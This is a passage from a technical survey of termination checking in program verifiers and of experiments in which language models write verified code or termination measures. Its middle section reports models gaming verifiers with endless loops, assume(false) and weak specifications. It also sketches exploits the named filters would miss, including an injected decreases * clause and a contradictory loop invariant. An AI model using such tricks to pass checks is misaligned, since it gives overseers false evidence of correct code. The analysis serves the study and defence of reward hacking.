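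Solver fuel does not affect verification of the looping sort, because the verifier checks the loop using its invariant and does not unfold it. Whether the sort passes depends on exemptions from termination checking, such as `decreases *` in Dafny or `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` in Verus.

### Unrolled loops in CBMC and Kani

A bounded model checker searches for a run that breaks an assertion, among all runs up to a certain length. CBMC does this for C, and Kani uses CBMC to do it for Rust. CBMC replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, so that the resulting program has no loops and a solver can examine every run of it. DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm*, a page of course notes, shows a loop that counts from x up to y, with three copies of the body and the precondition x < y. In simplified notation, the unrolled loop is:

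```
i := x;  count := 0
if i < y then { i := i + 1;  count := count + 1 }
if i < y then { i := i + 1;  count := count + 1 }
if i < y then { i := i + 1;  count := count + 1 }
if i < y then assume(false)
assert(count > 0)
```

Here the line before the assertion is `assume(false)`, which makes the solver ignore runs that need a fourth pass. The assertion count > 0 is true of the original loop, but count ≤ 3 would pass too, although x = 0 and y = 4 give a count of 4. That run terminates and violates count ≤ 3, so the check fails to establish even partial correctness, not just termination. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh state that bounded checking of this kind "only refutes, and does not prove".

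The remedy is an unwinding assertion, which replaces `assume(false)` with a check that the loop's test is now false. In the example, the assertion fails for x = 0 and y = 4, because i is 3 after three passes. If every unwinding assertion holds, the bound is large enough for all the inputs considered. CBMC's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* says this also establishes a high-level limit on execution time. This result is therefore stronger than a Dafny termination proof, which may give no such limit. However, it covers only the inputs that the test set-up allows, and *Kani* warns that an incorrect assumption in the set-up, such as `assume(false)`, makes the proof vacuous.

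According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC has generated unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, and `--no-unwinding-assertions` turns them off. Earlier versions generated them only on request, so an older "verification successful" may cover only short runs. CBMC warns users who set a bound without unwinding assertions. It also warns about `--partial-loops`, which lets a run leave a loop at the bound while the loop condition still holds, and so can report errors that the real program never has.

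An endless loop whose body does something fails its unwinding assertion at every bound, but an empty one may not. The Debian page lists an option, `--no-self-loops-to-assumptions`, that stops CBMC from simplifying `while(1){}` to `assume(0)`, so CBMC makes that replacement by default. `assume(0)` has the same effect as `assume(false)`. Going by this description, a C version of the looping sort with an empty loop would pass even with unwinding assertions on, unless the user adds the option.

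Kani reports a failed unwinding assertion as a failed verification. In the Kani tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, a bound of 1 is too low for the example, so Kani reports one failed check and 66 undetermined ones. Without any bound, Kani never finishes on that example.

Checking a loop up to a complete bound can take a long time. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor needs at most 93 passes on 64-bit numbers, so *Kani* sets the bound to 94, but the solver did not finish within an hour. The bound also depends on the size of the integers, so it must be recalculated for other integer types.

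### Loop contracts with and without a measure

Kani can avoid unrolling a loop if the programmer supplies an invariant in a loop contract. Kani checks that the invariant holds at the start, then gives the changed variables arbitrary values that satisfy it. On the path where the loop's test is true, it runs the body once, checks the invariant again and drops the path. On the path where the test is false, it continues to the code after the loop. This is Hoare's loop rule, which proves only partial correctness. *Loop Contracts*, a page in Kani's guide, gives an example in which x starts at 1 or more, the loop's test is always true, the body sets x to itself, and the invariant is x ≥ 1. Kani proves an assertion after the loop that x ≥ 1, though the program never reaches it, and would prove any other assertion there too. The guide calls such results unsound, though they are valid proofs of partial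 correctness.

Adding `#[kani::loop_decreases(x)]` makes Kani record x before and after the loop body and check that it decreased. Here x stays the same, so the check fails. For a loop that terminates, a correct measure upgrades the result to total correctness. The clause is optional, though Kani warns if it is missing. A design document, also titled *Loop Contracts*, had said that Kani would require it.

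A loop that passes with a complete bound is proved to terminate on the inputs checked. Replacing the bound with an invariant extends the proof to inputs of any size, but the proof no longer covers termination unless the programmer also adds a measure. For Euclid's algorithm, the contract version's time is not directly comparable with the unrolled version's hour, because the unrolled version also had to show that the result divides both inputs.

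Measures in Kani have to be single integers for now. According to the guide, Kani accepts a list of measures but CBMC does not process it correctly, so a loop that needs a lexicographic order has no termination proof in Kani. Kani does not check recursion for termination. When it verifies a recursive function against its contract, it assumes the contract for the inner call. Under that rule, a sort that only calls itself on the same input would satisfy any contract. Kani rejects contracts on functions that call each other in a cycle.

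### Switching off the check in Rocq and Agda

In Rocq, the command `Unset Guard Checking` turns off the termination check for the recursive definitions that follow, and the attribute `bypass_check(guard)` does so for one definition. SimonBoulier (2019), in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added the command. The manual page Rocq's *vernacular commands* warns that it can make the logic inconsistent, and its example shows how:

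```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
```

Rocq now accepts `f 0` as a proof of `False`, a type that should have no proofs. A sort could then return its input unchanged and still pass verification, as with the circular lemma `absurd()`.

Rocq reports that f is "guarded on 1st argument" even though it did not check, so the message after a definition is not evidence of termination. A reviewer should run `Print Assumptions` on the final theorem, because it reports unchecked recursion. In the manual's example, `Print Assumptions` prints "ackermann is assumed to be guarded" for a version of the Ackermann function that always terminates but that Rocq's check would reject. Lean's `#print axioms`, by contrast, doesn't report a partial function. The manual also shows how to write the Ackermann function with one recursive function inside another, which passes the check, so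 this exemption was unnecessary.

Agda, another proof assistant, has two such exemptions, one of which is the pragma `TERMINATING`. According to Agda's *Termination Checking*, the pragma turns off the check for one definition or a group of mutually recursive ones, and Agda then treats them as terminating. One of the page's examples defines a value `a` of an arbitrary type `A` by the equation `a = a`. If `A` is a false statement, this definition proves it. Agda's `--safe` mode rejects code that uses the pragma.

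The Agda documentation describes `NON_TERMINATING` as a safer version of `TERMINATING`. Agda does not unfold functions marked this way during type checking but does run them in the compiled program, much like partial functions in Lean. However, the documentation does not mention a requirement that the return type have a value. Without that requirement, the definition `a = a` could still serve as a proof of a false statement.

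### ACL2's program mode

ACL2, a theorem prover for programs written in a subset of Common Lisp, keeps unproved functions out of its logic. According to its documentation, ACL2 starts in logic mode, where each new definition adds an axiom, and users can switch to program mode to write and run functions without proving anything. ACL2's *:program* describes functions in this mode as "logically undefined" and notes that ACL2 skips theorem commands there. A looping sort defined in program mode would hang when run, but it would have no defining equation that a proof could use.

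To prove something about the function, the user has to move it to logic mode with the command `verify-termination`, which resubmits the definition and requires a termination proof. ACL2 users can therefore test code before proving that it terminates. Lean's `unsafe` is the closest equivalent, but Lean has no command that promotes an unsafe function in this way.

The separation is not perfect. ACL2's *Defun-mode-caveat* warns that running a program-mode function could in principle cause errors in the underlying Lisp that damage the system and make it unsound. The developers have never seen this happen and call their explanation "extremely paranoid".

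ACL2's *Verify-termination* describes a proof of "false" that the promotion command made possible up to version 3.4. The proof used a function foo(x, y) that stops when x or y is zero and otherwise calls foo(x + 1, y − 1). The correct measure is y. ACL2 processed the surrounding block of definitions twice, and on the second pass it skipped the definition that named y as the measure and guessed x instead. It then allowed an induction in which the case for x relied on the case for x + 1.

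With that induction, one could prove that every natural number is zero. If x is zero, the claim holds. If x is positive, the induction assumes that x + 1 is zero, which is false, so anything follows. The developers fixed the bug by making the second pass reuse the measure from the first. The bug shows why a tool must check the measure it uses for induction. The termination proof with y was valid, but the induction was still unsound because the tool had recorded x.

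The table compares the settings.

| Setting | Effect on soundness | Effect on termination |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel argument, `none` on exhaustion | None | The function always stops, but may never return a result unless someone proves that the fuel suffices |
| Fuel argument, default value on exhaustion | None, but a weak specification may accept the default as an answer | The function always stops, and an exhausted run looks like a finished one |
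| Solver fuel in Dafny, F* and Verus | None; too little makes true claims fail | None |
| Unrolling with unwinding assertions | None for the inputs checked | Proves that loops end within the bound, except possibly for an empty `while(1){}` in CBMC |
| Unrolling without unwinding assertions | Can miss wrong results in longer runs | Endless loops can pass |
| Kani loop contract without a measure | None for partial correctness | Endless loops can pass, with a warning |
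| Kani loop contract with a measure | None | Proves that the loop ends, but does not cover recursion |
| Rocq's `Unset Guard Checking`, Agda's `TERMINATING` | Can make false statements provable | Not checked |
| ACL2's program mode | Keeps the function out of the logic; a theoretical risk when it runs | Not checked until the user moves the function to logic mode |

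## Experiments in which language models wrote verified code

Language models have written endless loops to get past a verifier. Two published accounts describe this in Verus, and one of them shows the program. In both cases Verus did not yet require a decreases clause on loops. Neither account gives a rate. A reinforcement-learning experiment in Dafny, which rejects a plain endless loop by default, produced other kinds of cheating. The reported kinds do not include non-termination, but they come from only a handful of tasks.

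### An endless loop in place of a proof

The program is in an appendix to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. The function takes a list of numbers and must return a list of the same length, in which each entry is the largest number so far. For 3, 1, 4 the correct output is 3, 3, 4. In simplified notation, the model's answer was:

```
rolling_max(numbers) returns result
    ensures  result has one entry per number, and
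             entry i is the largest of numbers 0 to i
{
    max := smallest possible integer;  result := []
    for each x in numbers:
        if x > max then max := x
        append max to result
    loop { assert(true) }
    return result
}
```

The code above the endless loop is correct but has no proof. The `for` loop lacks an invariant, so the verifier can prove nothing about the contents of `result` after it. A proof that didn't rely on the endless loop would need invariants stating that `result` has one entry for each number processed, that `max` is the largest of those numbers, and that every entry so far is correct. It would probably also need a hint relating the largest of the first k + 1 numbers to the largest of the first k.

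The model added `loop { assert(true) }` instead. A loop without a `break` has no exit, so the verifier treats the return statement as unreachable and accepts the postcondition without any invariants. The edit turned a working program into one that never returns. Given 3, 1, 4, it computes the correct answer, 3, 3, 4, and then hangs. It also hangs on the empty list, so one test with a time limit would have exposed the problem.

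The assertion inside the loop has no effect, since the compiler removes it, but a script that searched for an empty `loop { }` would miss this program. Other disguises are easy to write:

```
i := 0
while i < 1
    invariant i = 0
{ }
```

After this loop, the verifier can assume both that i = 0 and that i is at least 1. These facts contradict each other, so it accepts every later claim. The program contains neither the word `loop` nor a condition that is obviously always true. No list of forbidden strings can cover all such loops, but requiring a `decreases` clause excludes them.

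According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Verus now requires a `decreases` clause to stop models from cheating with code that never terminates. Anyone scoring model-written code can therefore search for the names of a few known exemptions instead of trying to detect non-termination in general.

### How AlphaVerus rewarded verified code

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) set out to produce Verus training examples when fewer than ten public code repositories used Verus. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, translate programs from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs. They kept the 562 of its 782 programs that need proof annotations to verify. The model wrote the specification, program and proof in Verus.

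They did not retrain the model. Accepted translations went into a pool of examples, and later prompts included examples drawn from the pool. In each round the model made 256 attempts at each program. If none verified, a tree search tried to repair the attempts that at least had correct syntax, asking the model for new versions and preferring those with a higher score:

score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / (all functions)

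A file with two verified functions, one failing function and one error scores 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. If the verifier accepts endless loops, adding an endless loop to the failing function raises the score to 1. The search can therefore reward non-terminating code even though no training takes place.

The number of attempts also matters. One pass over 562 programs with 256 attempts each is 143,872 attempts, so a trick that the model tries once in ten thousand attempts should turn up about 14 times per pass. If nothing removes the attempts that use it, some of them become examples for the next round.

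A filtering stage was meant to remove faulty translations. Hand-written rules searched each verified program for features that make any program pass. Aggarwal and colleagues name `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to accept a false statement, `#[verifier::external]`, which makes it skip a function, and trivial preconditions. The language model then compared each translation with its Dafny original, and the pipeline dropped a translation if the model judged it different in enough of its answers. Finally, the pipeline prompted the model to meet the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and gave it 32 tries. If any try verified, the pipeline discarded the translation because its specification was too weak.

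With the filters on, the process produced 247 translated programs, which Aggarwal and colleagues put at around 45% of the collection.

### AlphaVerus without its filters

Aggarwal and colleagues tested what the filters contributed by turning them off and running the process on 100 DafnyBench programs. The number of "successful" translations rose quickly, mainly because the model had learned to write `assume(false)`, which appeared at first in one program and soon in all of them.

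`assume(false)` spread through the pool of example programs used in prompts. According to the paper's appendix, each call drew half of the available examples at random, so one program containing `assume(false)` would appear in about half of the prompts. With two such programs, about three quarters of the prompts would contain at least one. Every copy that verified was added to the pool, which made further copies more likely.

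After the researchers dealt with `assume(false)`, the model used other tricks, writing trivial specifications and, according to a figure caption, exploring "rare debug statements such as allowing infinite loops". Neither the caption nor the discussion gives a count. It is also unclear whether the model wrote an endless loop or used a setting that permits one, though Verus in late 2024 accepted plain endless loops without any special setting.

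The compiler deletes `assume(false)` but keeps the infinite loop, so a program that uses `assume(false)` can produce a wrong answer, while one that uses the loop never produces an answer. A test that checks the output and has a time limit catches both.

It is harder to say whether the full set of filters would stop endless loops. None of the rules Aggarwal and colleagues name concerns loops. They say the comparison step covers algorithms as well as specifications, but the prompt they print covers only whether the preconditions and postconditions match. A translation with a faithful specification and an endless loop in its body could pass that comparison.

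The step in which a model attempts to cheat would not catch an endless loop in the translated code either, because it tests only the specification. It could even make the pipeline discard good translations. In a version of Verus that accepts endless loops, a model that answered with one would meet every specification, including a perfect one. The prompt steers the model away from this by describing trivial solutions as usually short programs that return constant values.

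None of the examples printed in the paper appears to contain an endless loop. Two Verus programs that the model wrote from a given specification, one removing duplicates from a sorted list and one testing whether a number is prime, contain loops without a decreases clause. Both loops add one to a counter until it reaches a fixed limit, so they stop, but the proof does not establish this. Two translated programs have decreases clauses, as did their Dafny originals. Translation could therefore preserve a termination argument, but Verus did not require one.

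One of those translations shows a different failure. The Dafny original defines a function R with R(0) = 0. To get R(n), it subtracts n from the previous value if that value is greater than n, and otherwise adds n. R(1) to R(4) are therefore 1, 3, 6 and 2. The Verus version is specified to return n(n + 1)/2, which agrees up to n = 3 but gives 10 for n = 4. Its loop has a valid measure and only counts up to n, after which the program evaluates the formula. The program terminates and meets its specification, but the specification describes a different function. Aggarwal and colleagues present this program as an example of the system's translation ability, so the comparison with the original was unreliable even on the contracts it was designed to compare.

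A separate evaluation gave the system specifications written by others. It solved 32.9% of 85 functions from a Verus version of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 65.7% of 78 programs from MBPP, a similar set. A task counted as solved if any attempt verified. With 256 attempts, a trick that appears once in 200 answers has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once, so a rare trick can noticeably raise the score. The scores are some evidence against widespread use of endless loops, which would have met every specification and pushed the results towards 100%.

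The conference version of *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2025) still presents filtering as the way to prevent reward hacking. Its ablation supports this for `assume(false)`. For endless loops, the ablation shows only that the model produced them when the filters were off.

### Reinforcement learning with Dafny as the judge

In AlphaVerus, tricks spread through the prompt, but reinforcement learning can build them into the model itself. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. The 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks were all derived from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Each task had an English description, a Dafny specification and a method or function with an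 empty body.

For each task the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the others. The scoring first compiled each program with verification turned off and then ran the verifier:

- 1.0 if the program compiled, verified and passed the checks against cheating
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed those checks but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The checks compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and rejected `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. The scoring did not include running the program.

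The average held-out reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 after 430 training steps. The thesis's abstract gives these numbers as percentages, but they are not the percentages of programs that verified, because a program that only compiles also earns 0.1. If v is the share that verified, the average reward lies between v and v + 0.1(1 − v), so an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the answers verified. The starting average of 0.022 is possible even if no answers verified.

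Tan suspected that the model was exploiting the tasks and inspected the answers that the system had logged throughout training for five held-out tasks. The verified answers were mostly short, and over time they converged on a few templates. Tan describes three patterns.

Some specifications were trivial. A task called Cowbell Packing required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0.

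Other specifications contained the answer. A task about farm area defined a helper function that computed a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's output. The model called the helper. Tan counts this as hacking because the model did not have to devise an algorithm, but the resulting program is correct and returns 8 for a 5 by 3 field, as specified. It would satisfy a user who wanted the program but would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to train or measure programming skill.

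The last pattern came from the 0.1 reward for compiling. The model drifted towards templates that compile, even when they did not verify.

The catalogue does not include non-termination. Five tasks are about 2% of the held-out set, so the catalogue cannot rule out a rare trick. Endless loops probably played little part, though, because Dafny rejects them by default. Without an exemption, an endless loop would earn 0.1, no more than an empty body that compiles. Returning 0 was also an easier way to earn reward than getting around the termination check.

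The model would probably have learned to write endless loops during training if the checker had accepted them. Suppose it writes one in 1% of its answers to a task that it cannot solve honestly. The run made about thirteen passes over the training tasks, with eight answers per task in each pass. That gives roughly 104 answers to the task and a 65% chance that at least one contains the loop. The loop would be the only one of its group of eight answers to get full reward, so training would reinforce it. Since the same loop works on every method, it would then spread to other tasks, as `assume(false)` did in AlphaVerus.

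A model that had learned such a trick would verify nearly every task that has a method to fill in. Tan's held-out reward stopped improving at 0.581 and ended at 0.539, which suggests that the model never found a trick that general. The weak specifications raised the reward only on the tasks that had them.

### Harder tasks and a change in the reward

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and for how much the specification gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks. The ratings concerned specifications, so the filtering would not have removed a task because an endless loop could pass it.

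On the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Programs that compiled but did not verify could account for all of the final reward, so the final share of verified programs was between zero and 9.7%.

For the next run, Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with Dafny's error messages after every failure. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Changing the specification or bypassing verification now incurred a penalty of 0.5. In the initial run, such cheating had scored 0, the same as a program that does not compile, so a model that could not find an honest solution had lost nothing by cheating.

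The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. The abstract compares 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous run, but the model, the number of attempts and the measure had all changed. Tan acknowledges that the first two changes make the comparison unreliable as a test of error feedback. Most of the gain came from better first attempts. Among 320 logged held-out runs, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded at the first attempt.

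### Where the model's text begins

A model can use `decreases *` on a loop only if it can also add the mark to the method's header. The checks that Tan lists would miss this addition because they compare only preconditions and postconditions.

In the later runs the model did not write the whole file. It returned separate pieces of text, which the system inserted into a template. Tan prints one reply whose piece for the method body is just `{}`. The piece therefore includes the opening brace, which means that it starts immediately after the header's last clause. Dafny accepts a decreases clause there, so an assembled program could look like this:

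```
method solve(n: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == Answer(n)
  // the model's text starts here
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The preconditions and postconditions are unchanged, and the text contains neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`. The program would earn full reward under the checks Tan names unless the system also rejected text before the brace. The final pass rate of 31.1% suggests that the model did not learn to write such programs, since the same few lines would work for every method.

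Putting the opening brace in the template would close this gap if the system also rejected any answer that closes the method early and starts another. Running `dafny audit` on the assembled file would reveal the mark. Running the code on one small input with a time limit would also catch this example, without anyone having to predict how the model might write it.

### The Lean experiments in the same thesis

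In the second half of the thesis, Tan kept the model fixed and built a system around it that splits a Lean task into smaller proof goals, tries each one, and reassembles the results. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, the system's pass rate was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% when the model repaired its own failed attempts directly. On VERINA, another verified-coding benchmark, the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

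Here the model writes definitions as well as proofs, so it chooses how its functions recurse. The final check rejects altered theorem statements, unfinished proofs, the placeholders `sorry` and `admit`, unsound axioms and "unsafe constructs", which probably include Lean's `unsafe` keyword. The list does not mention `partial`, but it is of little use in tasks with a separate correctness theorem.

With `partial_fixpoint`, however, a model could submit a program like the exact-square test based on Dorais' search, which is provably correct but does not always return. Tan's list does not clearly exclude such a program. Unlike the looping sort, it would save the model little work, because the model would still have to write a search that would be correct if it always ended and then prove a theorem about it.

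### When the program is already written

In some experiments people supply the program, and the model adds only the proof. Any new executable code is then suspicious, which makes the `rolling_max` trick easy to detect. *DafnyPro* (2026) does this for Dafny. It reports that earlier systems let the model rewrite the whole program with annotations, so the model could change the logic, for example by initialising a variable differently. It also reports that the checks used with DafnyBench miss some of these changes. Its tool uses Dafny's parser to remove the added annotations and then requires the remaining code to be identical to the original.

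Comparing the final program with the original, with all annotations stripped, would expose an added endless loop because a loop is executable code. It would not catch an added `decreases *` clause, which is an annotation, so a separate rule would have to forbid it. The consequences would be milder than in a task where the model writes the program. The model could skip the termination proof for an existing loop, but it could not add a loop that hangs, so the final program would stop whenever the original does.

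When the model writes both parts, there is no original to compare with. *AxDafny* (2026) uses this setup and lists termination arguments among the annotations that Dafny needs. Dafny's default termination check also rejects some answers. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports that a program by Claude failed because Dafny could not show that the number of unvisited cells in a grid falls on every pass.

Training against a verifier can also teach a model to write termination measures. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote clauses such as `decreases |enrollments| - i`, which its predecessor had not produced in 128 attempts. Dafny can usually guess this measure for a loop that counts up to a limit, so the clause is weak evidence of skill. The postcondition in the same example requires only a count between zero and the number of enrolments, so a method that always returned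 0 would terminate and satisfy it.

### Comparing the experiments

In the vericoding benchmark, Dafny's default termination check applies to the Dafny tasks, and `partial` is of little use in the Lean tasks. For the Verus tasks, the termination guarantee depends on whether the version that Bursuc and colleagues ran already required `decreases` clauses.

The table separates what each checker would allow from what researchers observed. The lack of reported endless loops is weak evidence that models didn't write them if nobody was looking. It is stronger evidence if an endless loop would have solved almost every task and scores still stayed low.

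| Experiment | Could an endless loop pass? | Named checks against cheating | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, Verus, 2024 | Yes, without any exemption | `assume(false)`, `#[verifier::external]`, trivial preconditions, comparison with the original, attempts to cheat | Hacks "allowing infinite loops" when the filters were off, with no count |
| *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Verus | Yes, before Verus required decreases clauses | The current Verus requirement for a decreases clause | One printed program with an endless loop |
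| Tan, reinforcement learning in Dafny, 2026 | Only with an exemption such as `decreases *`, which the named checks would miss | Changed `requires` or `ensures`, `assume false`, `{:verify false}` | Weak and leaky specifications in five logged tasks; non-termination not in the catalogue |
| Tan, proof search in Lean, 2026 | Possibly with `partial_fixpoint`, but only with a real proof | Changed theorem statements, `sorry`, `admit`, unsound axioms, unsafe constructs | 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks solved |
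| Vericoding benchmark, 2025 | In Dafny only with an exemption; in Verus it depends on the version | A scan for known tricks, such as assuming something false | Roughly 9% of specifications in the inspected sample too weak |
| *DafnyPro*, 2026 | Not as new code, since the program must stay the same | Comparison of the code after removing annotations | Earlier systems let models change the program's logic |

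## Experiments on language models proving termination

A verifier that demands total correctness rejects the looping sort, but it also rejects a correct program if nobody can supply a termination measure for it. How practical it is to demand total correctness therefore depends on how often language models can find measures. In published experiments, the best recent models found one for more than nine in ten small C loops over integers, at a cost of about 2 to 29 cents per program. Two earlier models did worse on functions that combine two separate problems. None of the experiments covered concurrent programs, programs that use linked data structures in memory, or large programs.

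### Finding a measure for two variables

Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, use this function on integers as an example:

```
f(x, y) = empty list         if x < 0
f(x, y) = f(x + y, y - 1)    otherwise
```

Neither argument is a measure on its own. While y is positive, x rises, and although y falls at every call, it has no lower limit. Their measure combines the two:

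m(x, y) = (y + 1)² + 2x = y² + 2y + 1 + 2x

For the next call, x becomes x + y and y becomes y − 1, so the measure becomes:

m(x + y, y − 1) = y² + 2(x + y) = y² + 2y + 2x

The measure therefore falls by exactly 1 at each call. The function calls itself only when x is at least 0, and then neither (y + 1)² nor 2x is negative, so the calls have to end. Starting from x = 3 and y = 2, the values are:

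| x | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| m(x, y) | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The function stops after seven recursive calls, well within the limit of 16 that a starting value of 15 allows.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use almost the same loop, with the sign of y reversed:

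```
while x > 0
{ x := x - y;  y := y + 1 }
```

They prove that no linear expression ax + by + c, with constants a, b and c, is a measure for it. Each pass lowers such an expression by ay − b. This is positive for every y only if a is 0 and b is negative, but then the expression is negative when y is large enough.

They give two other termination arguments. One is lexicographic, with a first entry that is 1 − y while y is at most 0 and then 0, and a second entry that is x. The other is a multiphase measure that uses −y until −y becomes negative, then x. Checking any of these arguments takes routine algebra, but finding one requires first guessing its shape, and traditional tools usually search only a fixed list of shapes.

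### GPT-4 with a basic checking loop

In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to prove termination with GPT-4. They collected 281 C programs, each with one loop and only numeric variables. Their tool, Loopy, prompted the model for a measure and then for loop invariants to support it. It discarded the invariants that Frama-C could not confirm and used Frama-C to check the measure with the rest. Loopy tried up to five measures per program.

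GPT-4 proved termination for 49 of the programs with a basic prompt. Loopy proved it for 133 with a prompt that explained what a measure is, 170 after Kamath and colleagues added a description of lexicographic measures, and 181 after they added one of multiphase measures. The traditional tool Ultimate Automizer proved termination for 236. Loopy succeeded on 19 programs that Ultimate Automizer did not, so together they covered 255.

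When a measure failed, Loopy did not pass on the reason. The model simply tried again from the same prompt.

### What feedback helps

Medley and Manolios tested whether language models get better at proving termination when they are told why an attempt failed. They used two open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, with ACL2s, a version of ACL2 that has its own termination analysis. The model proposes a measure, and ACL2s checks its syntax and return type, then tries to prove that the measure decreases at every recursive call. If the proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample, and the model receives either the counterexample or the prover's diagnostic message.

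Their base collection has 42 terminating functions from a university course and past termination competitions. With error messages and counterexamples, gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems. The built-in analysis of ACL2s solved 65% and 63%. One of the hardest was this competition problem on natural numbers:

```
f(a, b) = f(3a, 2b)    if 0 < a < b
f(a, b) = 0            otherwise
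```

Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a falls by a third at each call. In two of twenty attempts, gpt-oss-120b found a working measure, which is 3b/a rounded down when 0 < a < b, and 0 otherwise. From a = 2 and b = 5, it takes the values 7, 5, 3 and 0. The factor of 3 ensures that the rounded value falls, because each call lowers 3b/a by b/a, which is more than 1. Without it, the measure could stay at 1, as when the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.27.

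Many of the 42 problems are public, so a model might have memorised their solutions. Medley and Manolios therefore generated hundreds of new functions by combining existing ones in three ways:

- Stacking adds a yes-or-no argument that selects one of two functions and never changes.
- Racing flips that argument at every call, so the two functions take turns.
- Fusing puts one function inside the recursive step of the other, so the result of one recursive call becomes an argument of another.

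For stacked and raced functions, the sum of the two original measures is a valid measure, because each call lowers one and leaves the other unchanged. The sum is not valid for the fused function that Medley and Manolios print, although they claim it works for fused functions too. That function fuses list reversal with list joining, and the sum is the length of the list still to reverse plus the length of one of the lists to join. With two elements to reverse and an empty list to join, the sum starts at 2. The outer call then receives a one-element list from the inner call, and the sum rises to 3. A lexicographic measure with the yes-or-no argument as its first entry works. The error does not affect the experiments below, which all use stacked functions.

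Nine ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time, varied the feedback the model received after a failure. At the lowest level it received none. Higher levels added its last rejected measure, then syntax and type errors, then failed proofs and counterexamples. The model could also receive all its earlier attempts. Each problem had a thirty-minute limit.

Both models did best with full error feedback and no history, even though the history adds information. Asking gpt-oss-120b again with no feedback was among its four best settings, which suggests that Loopy lost less than one might expect by withholding the reasons.

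gpt-oss-120b sometimes got stuck. In one case it tried adding 3121 to a failing measure, then 3122, then 3123, and so on until it reached its token limit. Syntax and type errors were more common than failed proofs. A frequent cause of these errors was that ACL2's `floor` takes two arguments, while in many languages it takes one.

### Splitting a function into its loops

Proving that a stacked function terminates is no harder than proving it for both of its parts, if the model splits the function into those parts. Medley and Manolios chose ten difficult stacked functions and ran gpt-oss-120b twenty times on each of the original functions they contain. If the model solves one part in 80% of runs and the other in 50%, it should solve the stacked function in about 40% of runs if it splits the problem perfectly.

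gpt-oss-120b did no better than this estimate on seven of the ten functions, and often did worse. A prompt that explained how stacking works and how to combine the two measures brought no major improvement. The individual rates are rough because each function had only twenty runs. In a second run of the experiment with different feedback, the model fell below the estimate on every function where it had previously exceeded it.

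ACL2s has a built-in analysis that splits a function into loops and reports a termination core, which is a loop that it cannot prove terminates. Medley and Manolios gave each core to gpt-oss-120b, passed the model's measure back to the analysis as a hint, and repeated this until the model failed or the analysis proved that the whole function terminates.

This combination proved 39% more stacked functions than gpt-oss-120b alone with its best feedback, and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis. The model alone therefore proved more than twice as many as the built-in analysis. However, the built-in analysis solved nine problems that the model did not.

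The benchmark favours this method because each stacked function consists of two separate functions, and the analysis recovers exactly those two. The gain would probably be smaller for functions whose loops share variables. The weakness may matter less in a verifier such as Dafny, which already splits the work at loop boundaries because each loop has its own measure.

### Later models on C loops

Li and colleagues tested models from 2026 on 358 terminating C programs with one loop each. The programs come from two overlapping public collections, one of which is Loopy's collection with duplicates removed. Their tool, RAINFALL, marks four places in the program where the model may write. The model fills them with variables that record the measure before and after each pass through the loop, and assertions that the measure falls. Ultimate Automizer checks the assertions, and the model gets up to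 five chances to correct a failure.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of the 358 programs terminate. It had proved 302 after the first answer and 321 after one correction. Loopy, which Li and colleagues reran with the same model, proved 314. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, proved 311, and Ultimate Automizer proved 283. Together, RAINFALL and PROTON proved 346.

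With the newer model, the 2024 method proved termination for 164 of the 188 programs (87%) in Loopy's collection, compared with 64% in the original experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues removed 93 duplicates and set different limits. Still, much of the improvement since 2024 probably comes from better models rather than better ways of using them.

Li and colleagues compared five models on the other collection, which has 170 programs:

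| Model | Programs proved | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | $0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | $0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | $0.287 |
| MiniMax V2.7 | 156 | $0.039 |
| Qwen-Plus 3.6 | 138 | $0.077 |

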